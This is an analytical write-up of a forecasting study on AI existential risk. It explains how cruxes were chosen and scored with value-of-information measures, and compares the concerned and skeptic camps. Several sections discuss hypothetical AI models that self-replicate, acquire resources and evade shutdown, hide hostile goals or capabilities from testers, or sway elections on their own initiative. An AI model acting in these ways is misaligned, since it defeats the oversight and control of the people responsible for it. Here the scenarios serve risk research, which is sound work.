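Demonstrations could count as evidence only if the two camps named them in advance and described them clearly enough for someone to judge later whether each had happened. To find which answers would matter most, and to whom, the Forecasting Research Institute then used two scores adapted from information theory. One measured how much a single person would learn from an answer, and the other how much closer the answer would bring two people's views.

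### From 250 ideas to four questions

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes on the video calls and in forum threads, some on particular topics such as policy and robotics. The team explained to participants how it would measure the quality of a crux, and also considered suggestions from AI experts in another of the institute's projects.

Every two weeks the team quickly turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants answered these with flash forecasts, spending about ten minutes on each. The team then reworked the best candidates into stricter questions and asked for in-depth forecasts, which took about an hour and included written reasons.

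Only four questions received in-depth forecasts. One was whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Another was about two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. A third was whether the US government would carry out at least five of 12 policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser published at Open Philanthropy in April 2023. The last was whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The institute had been asking about growth since the start of the project, and this question had no flash version.

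In the flash version, the question about disasters gave only thresholds: at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and then, within three years, at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The in-depth version needed two rounds of clarification in May 2023. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without them, but a terrorist attack with a biological weapon would count if AI had made the weapon much more dangerous. Damage meant economic destruction, not just a fall in share prices. More than 80 percent of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would also have to believe that the disaster would not have passed the thresholds without AI developed after 2022.

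The same 80 percent rule applies to the ultimate question. Half of the panel would come from Open Philanthropy's work on global health and half from its work on long-run dangers to humanity. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count as an existential catastrophe.

Questions written in a hurry could score low because they were poorly worded, even if their subject was important. One flash question asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that everything depended on who was judging, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast". Both camps considered instrumental convergence important, yet the median member of each camp expected to learn nothing from this question. Since the team used the flash rounds to decide which questions deserved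 an hour, it may have lost some good ideas to poor wording.

### Three answers and a fourth derived from them

For each candidate the institute asked every participant for the risk of catastrophe, P(U), the chance of the crux, P(C), and the risk if the crux resolved yes, P(U | C). It did not ask for the risk if the crux resolved no, which follows from rearranging the formula in the used-car example:

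P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28 percent. Her forecast if it does not must then be

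(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7 percent.

This saves everyone a forecast, but it also moves any error into a number that the participant never gave. Suppose Alice had answered 35 percent instead of 28 after a bad night's sleep. The formula would lower her forecast for the other case from 15.7 to 11.9 percent, although she had not reconsidered it. (The prompt also left participants to decide whether they were judging the event's effects or what it would reveal about the world, which affects the meaning of the answers but not the arithmetic.)

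Some participants gave answers that contradicted each other. If a person gives an event a 10 percent chance and would put the risk at 50 percent if it happened, the overall risk must be at least 5 percent. If that person had put the overall risk at 1 percent, the formula would give a negative number. The institute asked such participants to revise their answers and dropped six sets that were still contradictory. It dropped seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0 or 100 percent if the crux resolved no, since these were probably mistakes. In all, it dropped 13 of 647 sets, or 2 percent. Four of the 13 concerned the question of whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5 percent or more in 2030.

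The low error rate shows that participants understood the task, but not that their estimates were good. Estimates can be coherent by luck, and even careless ones can easily be coherent when the crux is unlikely. Participants also left a fair number of questions unanswered, since 22 people answering all 37 questions would have produced 814 sets of estimates.

### Value of information

A year before the study, *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed a way to score questions before anyone knew the answers. Its "Evidence Ratio" is the difference between the average forecast of a later outcome if an event happens and the average forecast if it does not, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each case. In one illustration, forecasters give a 45 percent chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10 percent if it does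 not. If opinions in both cases had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ratio would be 3.5. The ratio would be about zero for the question of whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, because forecasts of growth are the same either way.

The ratio does not include the chance that the event will happen, so a footnote in the paper advises teams to look for questions between two extremes. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make nuclear extinction seem far more likely, but the chance of such an attack may be below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more probable, perhaps 1 to 10 percent, but would hardly change anyone's view of extinction.

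The 2023 study scored each crux by its value of information (VOI), which is roughly how much a person expects the answer to the crux to change their forecast of U. More exactly, VOI is the improvement the person expects in their forecast's grade from learning that answer first. The grade is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened, which penalizes confident mistakes severely.

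The calculation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For an updated forecast p and an original forecast q it is

D(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U)).

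The published figures use logarithms to base 10. For Alice, a yes would take her from 20 to 28 percent, a divergence of 0.00797. A no would take her from 20 to 15.7 percent, a divergence of 0.00267. Her VOI is therefore

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

VOI can be zero but never negative, because a coherent forecaster cannot expect to do worse by knowing more.

A score of 0.0045 means little until there is something to compare it with, and Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had applied these measures to AI questions. They compared each score with the highest possible one. The best conceivable question for Alice is U itself. If an infallible crystal ball told her the answer, she would expect to go to 100 percent with a probability of 20 percent and to zero with a probability of 80 percent. This is worth

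0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) = 0.217.

Her crux thus achieves 2.08 percent of the maximum. The concerned group's leading cruxes had scores of about this size.

The percent of maximum (POM) is especially important for comparing the two camps because the maximum VOI depends on a person's starting forecast. A question that revealed the answer with certainty would have a VOI of about 0.24 for someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1 percent, who already feels almost sure of the answer. In raw VOI, even a perfect question for the median skeptic would rank below Alice's modest one.

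Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many participants were working with tiny probabilities, and in their view a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. The logarithm narrows the gap between these two changes but still scores the second one higher. The change from 15 to 18 percent is 30 times as large as the other by subtraction, and about nine times as large by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent scores higher only as a share of the maximum, at 4.9 percent against 0.8 percent. For anyone who shares the intuition behind the log scale, percent of maximum is therefore the right measure for comparing the camps, rather than the raw scores.

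Participants could also differ widely on which question was most informative. When the institute took each person's own most informative question, the median score was 5.3 percent of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the skeptics. A person whose forecast is 25 percent might reach a score of 5.3 percent by naming an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. The forecast would fall to about 6 percent if the event happened and rise to about 30 percent if it didn't. A person whose forecast is 1 percent might reach 9.5 percent by naming an equally likely event that would raise the forecast to 3.4 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.4 percent if it didn't.

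These figures are probably too high. The largest of some 30 rough estimates tends to be large partly by chance, and participants made most of the estimates in ten minutes.

### What a very low forecast allows

A person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot coherently expect to become much more worried. If some event would raise this person's forecast to 1 percent, the person can give that event at most a 10 percent chance, because the chance of the event times 1 percent cannot exceed the present forecast of 0.1 percent. The chance can be that high only if the forecast would fall to zero without the event. For an event that would raise the forecast to 20 percent, the concerned group's final median, the limit is 0.5 percent.

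The same rule is much less restrictive for people with higher forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 25 percent could in principle give a chance of nearly 80 percent to news that would lower it to 5 percent. A skeptic's low score is therefore not a sign of stubbornness, since even an open-minded person who thinks something is very unlikely should expect to keep thinking so.

VOI gives little weight to unlikely events, even those that would change a forecast greatly. For a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1 percent, an event that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 50 percent scores about 0.35 percent of the maximum. An event with a 1 in 5 chance that would only double the forecast, to 0.2 percent, scores 1.3 percent. That ordering makes sense for deciding which question to research, but it would be a poor guide for designing a warning system, where the concern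 is how to respond if the forecast changes, however unlikely that is. The institute therefore listed red flags and green flags separately, by the size of the change alone.

A skeptic's VOI also depends on how likely the skeptic thinks the crux is, and the other camp may dispute that estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated an alternative score that combined the skeptics' changes of forecast with the concerned group's estimate that the event would happen. This score shows how much the concerned group expects the skeptics to learn. On the ARC Evals question, the skeptics' median score rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second in their ranking. A large difference between the two scores suggests a bet, because one side thinks the other will be more surprised than it expects to be.

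### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between a particular pair of people. Two people can learn a great deal from an answer and still disagree as much as before. The institute calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one member of the concerned group.

To measure the disagreement between two forecasts, a and b, it asks what each person would gain, in the logarithmic grade, by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. The sum of the two gains is

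gap(a, b) = D(a ‖ b) + D(b ‖ a).

VOD is a pair's present gap minus the gap expected after the crux resolves. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux for that pair, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. The maximum VOD equals the present gap and would mean that the pair is expected to agree completely.

Two people rarely agree on how likely the crux is, so calculating the expected gap requires a shared probability. The institute converts each person's probability to odds, multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer this to a simple average because it treats probabilities multiplicatively, consistent with the log scale, and because the shared probabilities of yes and no still add up to 100 percent.

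A near-perfect convergent crux is easy to invent. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob at 40. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it did not. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44, so learning whether it happened would remove 99.3 percent of their disagreement. Until the evidence on growth comes in, Alice and Bob can stay far apart for years. The example therefore shows a mistake in Rosenberg and colleagues' remark elsewhere that if a question could do so much for two people who disagree a lot, they would already disagree less.

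Nothing in the study came near this. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) announced the full report on March 11, 2024, and the institute put calculators for both scores online. The report's main example uses the ARC Evals question and a pair of participants, the skeptic Blake and Yael from the concerned group. Nearly all participants agreed that a yes on this question would be bad news, and Blake and Yael's score was the median of the 121 pairs. The log-scale gaps in the last column follow from the formula above.

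| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Gap on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave a yes a 15 percent chance, or odds of 0.176, and Yael 31.5 percent, or odds of 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a shared probability of 22.17 percent. The expected gap on the log scale is then

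0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466.

This is about 5.3 percent below the present 0.493, and it matches the published figure of 5.35 percent apart from rounding.

The report also gives the result in percentage points, but that figure seems to be slightly wrong. It puts the expected gap at 21.48 points, down 1.22 from 22.7. Weighting the gaps in points by the same probabilities gives about 21.7, a reduction of just over 1 point, or 4.6 percent. The published figure is 22.7 reduced by 5.35 percent, so the report appears to apply the percentage reduction in the log-scale gap to the gap in points. The abstract's figure of "approximately 1 percentage point" is right either way.

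The shared probability matters more. Yael's forecasts are coherent, so Yael expects to stay at 22.9 percent on average: at a 31.5 percent chance of a yes, the rise to 30.5 percent after a yes and the fall to 19.4 percent after a no balance out. Blake hardly moves either way. If Yael's probability is right, the expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points, and the log-scale gap grows by a fraction of a percent. If Blake's 15 percent is right, the log-scale gap shrinks by almost 10 percent. The reported 5.35 percent lies between the two. The predicted convergence assumes that Yael overestimates the chance of a yes, so someone who trusts Yael's estimate should expect no convergence from this crux.

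### How firm the rankings are

With groups this small, one question could have scored higher than another by chance. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues randomly drew many simulated groups of 11 from the real participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a group. They recalculated each question's median VOI in every simulated group, then counted how often one question scored higher than another.

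In the concerned group, the growth question ranked above almost every other question in all the samples. The question of whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates did nearly as well. The group's other leading questions usually stayed fairly high, but their order was less certain. The lower rankings were very noisy. For example, a question about sudden gains in the efficiency of AI systems ranked near the bottom in the real data but did about as well as many others in the samples.

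The skeptics' ranking was weaker. Their top question, on whether superforecasters would become more worried, beat each of the others in about 75 percent of the samples. It had also lost four sets of forecasts to incoherent or implausible answers. The question about US policy ranked sixth among those with deadlines in or before 2030, but it beat the next question in only about half the samples.

The order of questions at the bottom of the skeptics' ranking means almost nothing, because the scores there are practically all zero. The median skeptic's VOI was exactly zero on 13 of the 37 questions and below a trillionth on five more. A median of zero means that roughly half the group or more would not change their forecasts, but a few others might still change theirs a lot.

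Readers who try to rebuild the scores from the published medians will often get them wrong. On the in-depth question about escalating disasters, the median skeptic gave a 0.25 percent chance of a yes, and the median forecast of catastrophe after a yes was 1.3 percent. Someone with both answers and a current forecast of catastrophe of 0.1 percent would score about 0.7 percent of the maximum. The skeptics' median score was 0.01 percent, because different people were in the middle on each number.

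The resampling covered VOI but not VOD, although the study's most prominent result, on the ARC Evals question, is a VOD score. The 121 pairs make that result look better supported than it is. They all come from the same 22 people, so replacing one person would change 11 pairs. Resampling also doesn't measure whether the same people would give the same answers again.

Three of the in-depth questions also had flash versions, which provide some evidence on this last point. Each score below is the median share of the disagreement that the answer is expected to remove. A negative score means the disagreement is expected to grow.

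| Question | Flash forecast | In-depth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals: dangerous abilities found | 5.69% | 5.35% |
| Two escalating disasters caused by AI | 1.01% | −0.89% |
| US government carries out several of 12 policy ideas | −7.10% | 0.05% |

The ARC Evals score barely changed. The question about disasters went from slightly convergent to slightly divergent, and the one about policy went from strongly divergent to almost neutral. The wording of the policy question had also changed, from requiring four of the 12 policies in the flash version to requiring five, but that hardly seems enough to turn one of the most divisive questions in the set into a neutral one. The extra time for thought, or plain inconsistency, probably explains much of the change. The other 30 flash questions were never reassessed in this way.

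Adding the scores together also would not show the cruxes' combined effect, because the institute asked about each crux separately and many of them overlap. If METR had already found that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, a later report that an AI had written and released a better version of itself might not add much. Or the two together might alarm people far more than either would alone. Participants gave no forecasts for such combinations, although by 2030 they will know how all the short-term questions turned out.

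## Which cruxes the two camps found

The ARC Evals question was the crux expected to bring the two camps closest together. It resolves yes if METR or another organization with similar aims concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild", outside a controlled setting.

### A warning sign for both camps

The skeptics' median probability of a yes was 1 percent, and eight of the 11 gave 4 percent or less. The concerned group's median was 25 percent, with answers from 3 to 60 percent. A yes would raise the skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Kim would go from 0.02 to 5 percent, because a self-copying AI with a hidden goal might escape detection for decades. "An AGI [artificial general intelligence] virus is an incredibly scary thing," Kim wrote. Gus would go from 0.5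 to 5 percent, because a yes would suggest that people were building systems that were on the way to acting independently.

When Rosenberg and colleagues excluded the question on growth by 2070, ARC Evals was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, 33 on its in-depth version and 16 on its flash version. Of the other 72 pairs, only seven had the runner-up as their best crux, which was whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked.

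The two camps' forecasts would converge mainly if the answer were no. The concerned group's median would then fall from 25 to 22.8 percent, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities coming to light, while the skeptics would stay roughly where they were. If the answer were yes, the skeptics' forecast would rise tenfold from 0.1 percent, an increase of less than one percentage point, and most of the concerned participants who expected to change their forecasts a lot would become more worried too.

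The effect is stronger for some pairs. Riley, from the concerned group, put the risk at 30 percent and the chance of a yes at 55 percent, while Flint, a skeptic, put them at 1.1 percent and 1 percent. After a no, Riley would drop to 23.9 percent and Flint would stay at 1.1 percent. The study combines their estimates into a 10 percent chance of a yes, so the result depends mostly on what happens after a no. The question is therefore expected to remove about 23 percent of their disagreement, even though a yes would push them further apart.

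The concerned group's median after a yes was 25 percent, the same as its starting forecast, but individual forecasts would change greatly in both directions. Five members would raise theirs by between 5 and 20 percentage points, mostly because dangerous AI would seem closer. Two would lower theirs substantially. Ume would go from 60 percent to 3, because Ume thinks a model that demonstrated these abilities would most likely share its makers' aims. Ume argues that nobody sensible would let a powerful and possibly hostile system try them out in an open setting, and that a hostile system clever enough to succeed would be foolish to show what it could do. Zoe would be slightly reassured because testers good enough to catch such behavior by 2030 would be a welcome sign.

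A no would not reassure everyone. Ume put the chance of a yes at 6 percent, and the formula for conditional forecasts implies that a no would raise Ume's forecast from 60 to almost 64 percent.

### What would count as evading deactivation

The written criteria left much to the testers' judgment. The evaluating body would decide by its own standards whether a model's abilities were "effective", and a test could substitute for real-world conditions if it resembled them closely enough. If several bodies disagreed, a panel would determine what most of them believed.

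One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the third ability ambiguous. It could mean that a model can rent space from several cloud companies and start new copies whenever someone deletes one, or that it can break into secure private computing clusters and run across them. The reader thought the second would be much harder than anything else in the criteria, since leading models need specialized hardware and a human team would need engineers to set it up.

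Participants had noticed the same ambiguity. Wesley, from the concerned group, said the forecast would vary "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown. Zoe thought a yes was unlikely because copies running on rented computers leave logs that investigators can follow, so a model would have to find other machines, perhaps by hacking into them. Someone who had only an easier form of resistance in mind would have had much less reason to answer no.

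The skeptics who thought a yes answer was fairly likely expected it to mean little. Ash could imagine a model meeting the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Blake, who put the probability of a yes at 15 percent, thought testers might pressure a model into behavior that they would then call a sign of danger. Blake's estimate would have been far lower if the model had to act unprompted in the real world. Eve suspected that safety organizations had strong incentives to find that the criteria had technically been met.

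James was the only skeptic to say that the three abilities probably would not lead to disaster, and gave five reasons. The question could resolve yes even if the model barely had the abilities, could use them in the wild but was not in the wild, had harmed no one on purpose or by accident, and could not improve itself. A yes would also probably make people work harder on alignment and safeguards. The first four reasons are objections that the question's wording is too weak for the danger it is supposed to detect. The fifth is a prediction about society, and Riley, who was far more worried than James, also thought that a yes might bring a better policy response.

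Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the report, suggested a problem that affects many of the cruxes. When asked to imagine a crux resolving "yes", someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a model fighting off powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture an event that only technically meets the wording. Their answers would then differ even if they would react identically to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues think tighter wording would reduce this problem but doubt it could eliminate it.

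The vague wording was not the main obstacle, at least for Blake. During the study, a moderator asked Blake about a stricter version, in which an AI told to do something harmless, such as booking a table for dinner, began copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. Blake found this only "somewhat useful" as a crux, because one limited incident might frighten people into taking precautions and so lower the risk. Real physical harm would worry Blake a little more, and continued or escalating harm more still, but not radically more, given how hard it would be to kill everyone by 2100.

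### Each camp's leading questions

The table compares the ARC Evals question with three leading cruxes from each side. The first two figures in each row are the concerned group's medians, and the last two are the skeptics'. Because the figures are medians, those in the same row may not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
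|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals or a similar body finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
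| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The skeptics' second crux is whether a panel of the 20 most accurate superforecasters would give at least a 90 percent chance that a technology capable of killing everyone will exist by 2100. It reflects the skeptics' argument that killing everyone is very hard. In a forum discussion, Flint argued that an AI would have to consider humans worse than worthless to put maximum effort into wiping them out. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if the job took less than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Flint said it would. Claire, another skeptic, compared the situation to people and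 ants, saying that people leave ants alone partly because exterminating them would be so much work, and might not if it were easy.

Pascal then estimated when an AI might have that much power to spare. If AI made the world economy grow by 15 percent a year for 30 years but invented nothing radically new, Pascal thought causing human extinction would still take more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. It probably would not if growth were 30 percent a year for more than 30 years, or if the AI could rearrange molecules precisely. None of this could be settled by 2030, but the exchange had turned a vague dispute about motives into one about how much of its resources an AI would have to use, and Flint agreed that it was worth pursuing.

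The election question was about an AI acting without human direction, so a campaign that used AI to spread lies would not count. It appealed to skeptics who doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, as did their fourth-ranked question, which was whether developers would disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". That behavior could range from opening a bank account on its own to seizing weapons. The fifth-ranked question was whether an international AI safety body would be created with a budget of at least $20 million and both the United States and China as members.

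Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from each camp's interest in its own peers, the two camps' top cruxes did not overlap. This holds for the rankings they print, which use the raw value of information. If scores are instead measured as a share of the highest possible score, the ARC Evals question rises from eighth place among the skeptics to second, at 0.9 percent, and the election question falls to 0.03 percent. So the camps did share one important source of uncertainty, but the skeptics thought a yes too unlikely for the question to rank high in the raw scores.

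For the concerned group, the main crux unrelated to AI research was war between major powers. A war would count only if two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia officially declared war on each other. An undeclared war would not count, however destructive, which is a serious gap in a question meant to show how dangerous the world had become.

A yes on the alignment question required a theoretical solution that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work", as judged by a panel the concerned camp chose. Both groups put the chance of such a solution at 5 percent. If one were found, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2 percent, the lowest figure it gave for any event in the study, while the median skeptic's forecast would not change. Skeptics had not found the theory behind the danger very persuasive, so a theoretical solution gave them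 no reason to lower their forecasts.

### Why each camp watched its own side

Each camp's most informative question with a deadline by 2030 was about people who already agreed with that camp. The skeptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

One explanation is that participants defer to others in their social or intellectual circle. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated other people's changes of mind as evidence. If people whose reasoning they trusted became much more or much less worried, participants would infer that something important had happened. On this reading, a skeptic who changes their mind after the superforecasters do is responding to whatever persuaded the superforecasters.

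The same explanation accounts for how little each camp would learn from the other's experts. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts either way, and the other two would become somewhat less worried. Gus said that if these researchers could not convince skeptics now, it might not mean much either if they later changed their minds: "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind." The concerned group was a little more open. Its median member expected to gain 0.43 percent of the maximum from the question about superforecasters and 2.43 percent from the one about alignment researchers.

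Other leading cruxes also depended on trusted people. The lethal technology question was about what superforecasters would predict, and the concerned side would choose the judges of an alignment solution. Such questions are easy to settle by asking those people, and the questions may be good predictors of who will change their mind. They are less useful for finding out what evidence matters, because a person who is waiting for five researchers to halve their estimates still doesn't know what would make the researchers do it.

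### Good news that fails to arrive

The question about the five researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. In the pair with the median score, Riley's forecast was 30 percent and Claire's was 0.0000001 percent. Riley gave the researchers a 20 percent chance of becoming much less worried, and would move to 15 percent if they did and 33.8 percent if they did not. Claire gave them a 1 percent chance and would not change her forecast either way.

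Like Yael in the earlier example, Riley does not expect the gap to change on average. But Claire's 1 percent brings the pair's shared probability of a yes down to just under 5 percent. That makes the more likely outcome the one in which Riley's worry grows, and the score comes to −10.33 percent. (In percentage points the expected gap is about 32.9, up from 30. The published figure of 33.1 seems to contain the same slip as the one for Blake and Yael.)

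This is the opposite of the ARC Evals result. In both cases the skeptic hardly changes their view, the concerned person thinks the event is more likely than the skeptic does, and most of the expected change comes from the event not happening. The gap narrows if the event would have been bad news, because the concerned person becomes less worried, and widens if it would have been good news, because they become more worried.

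Several other questions fit the pattern. Falling investment in AI, a six-month pause in AI development and a language model that never describes violence would all reassure the median concerned participant. The concerned group thought all three more likely than the skeptics did, and the questions were mildly divergent. If the computing power needed for top performance on a leading AI test fell a hundredfold within one month, that would be bad news, since it would suggest that AI was improving itself. The concerned group's median forecast for this was 15 percent and the skeptics' was 2 percent, and the question was convergent. A question about a robot able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions was also convergent.

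Pascal and Ash would learn an unusual amount about each other's views from whether AI writes better AI without being asked. Pascal gave this a 75 percent chance and Ash gave it 10 percent. If it didn't happen, Pascal's forecast of catastrophe would fall from 9 to 6 percent, closer to Ash's 0.1 percent. That shift is large enough for the question to remove more than a fifth of their expected disagreement.

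A high convergence score therefore partly shows that the camps disagree about the next few years, and that the concerned group would become less worried if the skeptics' expectations proved right. It does not show that either side would come to accept the other's reasoning.

### Growth that would mean opposite things

The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, measured from the previous peak so that a rebound after a slump would not count. The median member expected the answer to have 8.93 percent of the maximum information value, far more than for any question with a 2030 deadline. Every concerned participant rated it more informative than any skeptic did.

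The camps' forecasts of such growth did not overlap. The concerned group's ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 43, and the skeptics' from 0.1 to 11.2 percent, with a median of 2. Across all 22 people, those who expected more growth also tended to expect more danger, with a correlation of 0.72.

But the participants disagreed about how the growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Both camps were divided. Six of the 11 concerned participants would become less worried and five would become more worried, while two of the skeptics would become less worried and five would become more worried.

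Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, disagreed about what rapid economic growth would indicate. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have much in common, so rapid growth would be a sign that AI was powerful. Stella thought it would be a sign that people had found a way to manage AI systems strong enough to transform the economy. In her view, a later catastrophe would then require a more powerful system to escape methods that had worked until then. It would also require the earlier AI systems to have failed to find better methods.

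| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Risk of catastrophe with it | 60% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 13.9% | 19.8% |

Their answers imply that Vincent's current forecast is about 30 percent and Stella's is about 10 percent. With the growth, their forecasts would be 59 points apart, and without it, Stella would be more worried than Vincent.

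Some of this split may be due to a clause in the criteria that excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella's argument begins from that clause. A participant who overlooked it, or who thought of growth mainly as a measure of what AI could do, was answering a somewhat different question. But Xander reached a similar conclusion without relying on the clause, reasoning that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, very advanced AI must already exist and had not killed everyone.

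People usually argue about whether AI will cause growth. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest spending more of that effort on what that growth would imply for risk. Their results support this, because Vincent and Stella would react to the economy in opposite ways even if they agreed about it perfectly.

### Six questions worth nothing to the median participant

The median member of each camp expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answers to six questions. These are the median chances each camp gave of a yes by 2030.

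| Event | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence, in different domains | 65% | 14% |
| At least 40 of 100 experts from other fields agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue self-preservation and resources | 50% | 30% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
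| Members of one US party are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten | 20% | 5% |

The camps' median forecasts on mandatory testing in the United States were 70 percentage points apart, the widest gap on any of the 37 questions, so one camp was going to be badly wrong. Yet neither camp's median participant thought the answer would affect the danger from AI.

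All six were flash questions, and participants left few explanations, so it is often unclear whether they rejected the idea or only the wording. For instrumental convergence, the wording seems to be the problem, since the ARC Evals question described related abilities more concretely and did well. Ume expected little from the published examples because they would not be hard to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found one. If a few undemanding papers are nearly certain to produce a yes, people can't learn much from it about powerful systems.

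The growth question had a low threshold and a doubtful connection to risk. More than half of the participants in each camp saw no clear relevance. Several pointed out that the American economy had grown at about 4 percent a year in earlier booms, including the late 1990s, so a yes might have nothing to do with AI. If AI were responsible, the growth could show either that people had made it safe enough to be useful or that it was becoming more powerful. The question about 15 percent growth set a threshold that no ordinary boom could reach, and it went to the top of the concerned group's list. Its connection to risk was still unclear, so participants disagreed about whether a yes should raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

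A law requiring testing is similarly ambiguous. It might make AI safer, but a government might pass it only after something had gone badly wrong. Participants seem mostly to have considered both what an event would cause and what it would reveal about the world in 2030, so the two effects could cancel out. The wording also left open which systems the law would cover, how hard the tests would be and what would happen to a model that failed. A more exact question might have made a better crux, but nobody in the study tried one.

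The remaining three look weaker as ideas. A partisan gap in concern about AI doesn't show whether the country will act. Neither camp's trusted circle included the experts from other fields, who were to be evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers. The question about articles and apps combined two achievements that depend on editors and customers as much as on ability, and an AI could easily manage one without the other.

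A question with no value in this sense can still help judge the participants. By 2030 anyone will be able to check who was right about testing, and so who had the better sense of politics. The score shows only that, in 2023, participants did not expect the answer to change their view of catastrophe.

### Red flags and green flags

Some events that scored low as cruxes would still change forecasts a great deal if they happened. The skeptics' largest red flag was the pair of escalating disasters. They gave it a median chance of only 0.25 percent, but it would raise their median forecast to 1.3 percent, thirteen times its starting level. The ARC Evals finding would raise the forecast tenfold. The published figures for an AI that sways an election are inconsistent. The tables list a 0.3 percent chance of the event and a forecast that rises to 1 percent if it happens, while the discussion lists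 0.4 and 1.5 percent. The event is a red flag under either set of figures. All three events would contradict the skeptics' belief that AI would do little serious harm by 2030 and that people would control it if it began to.

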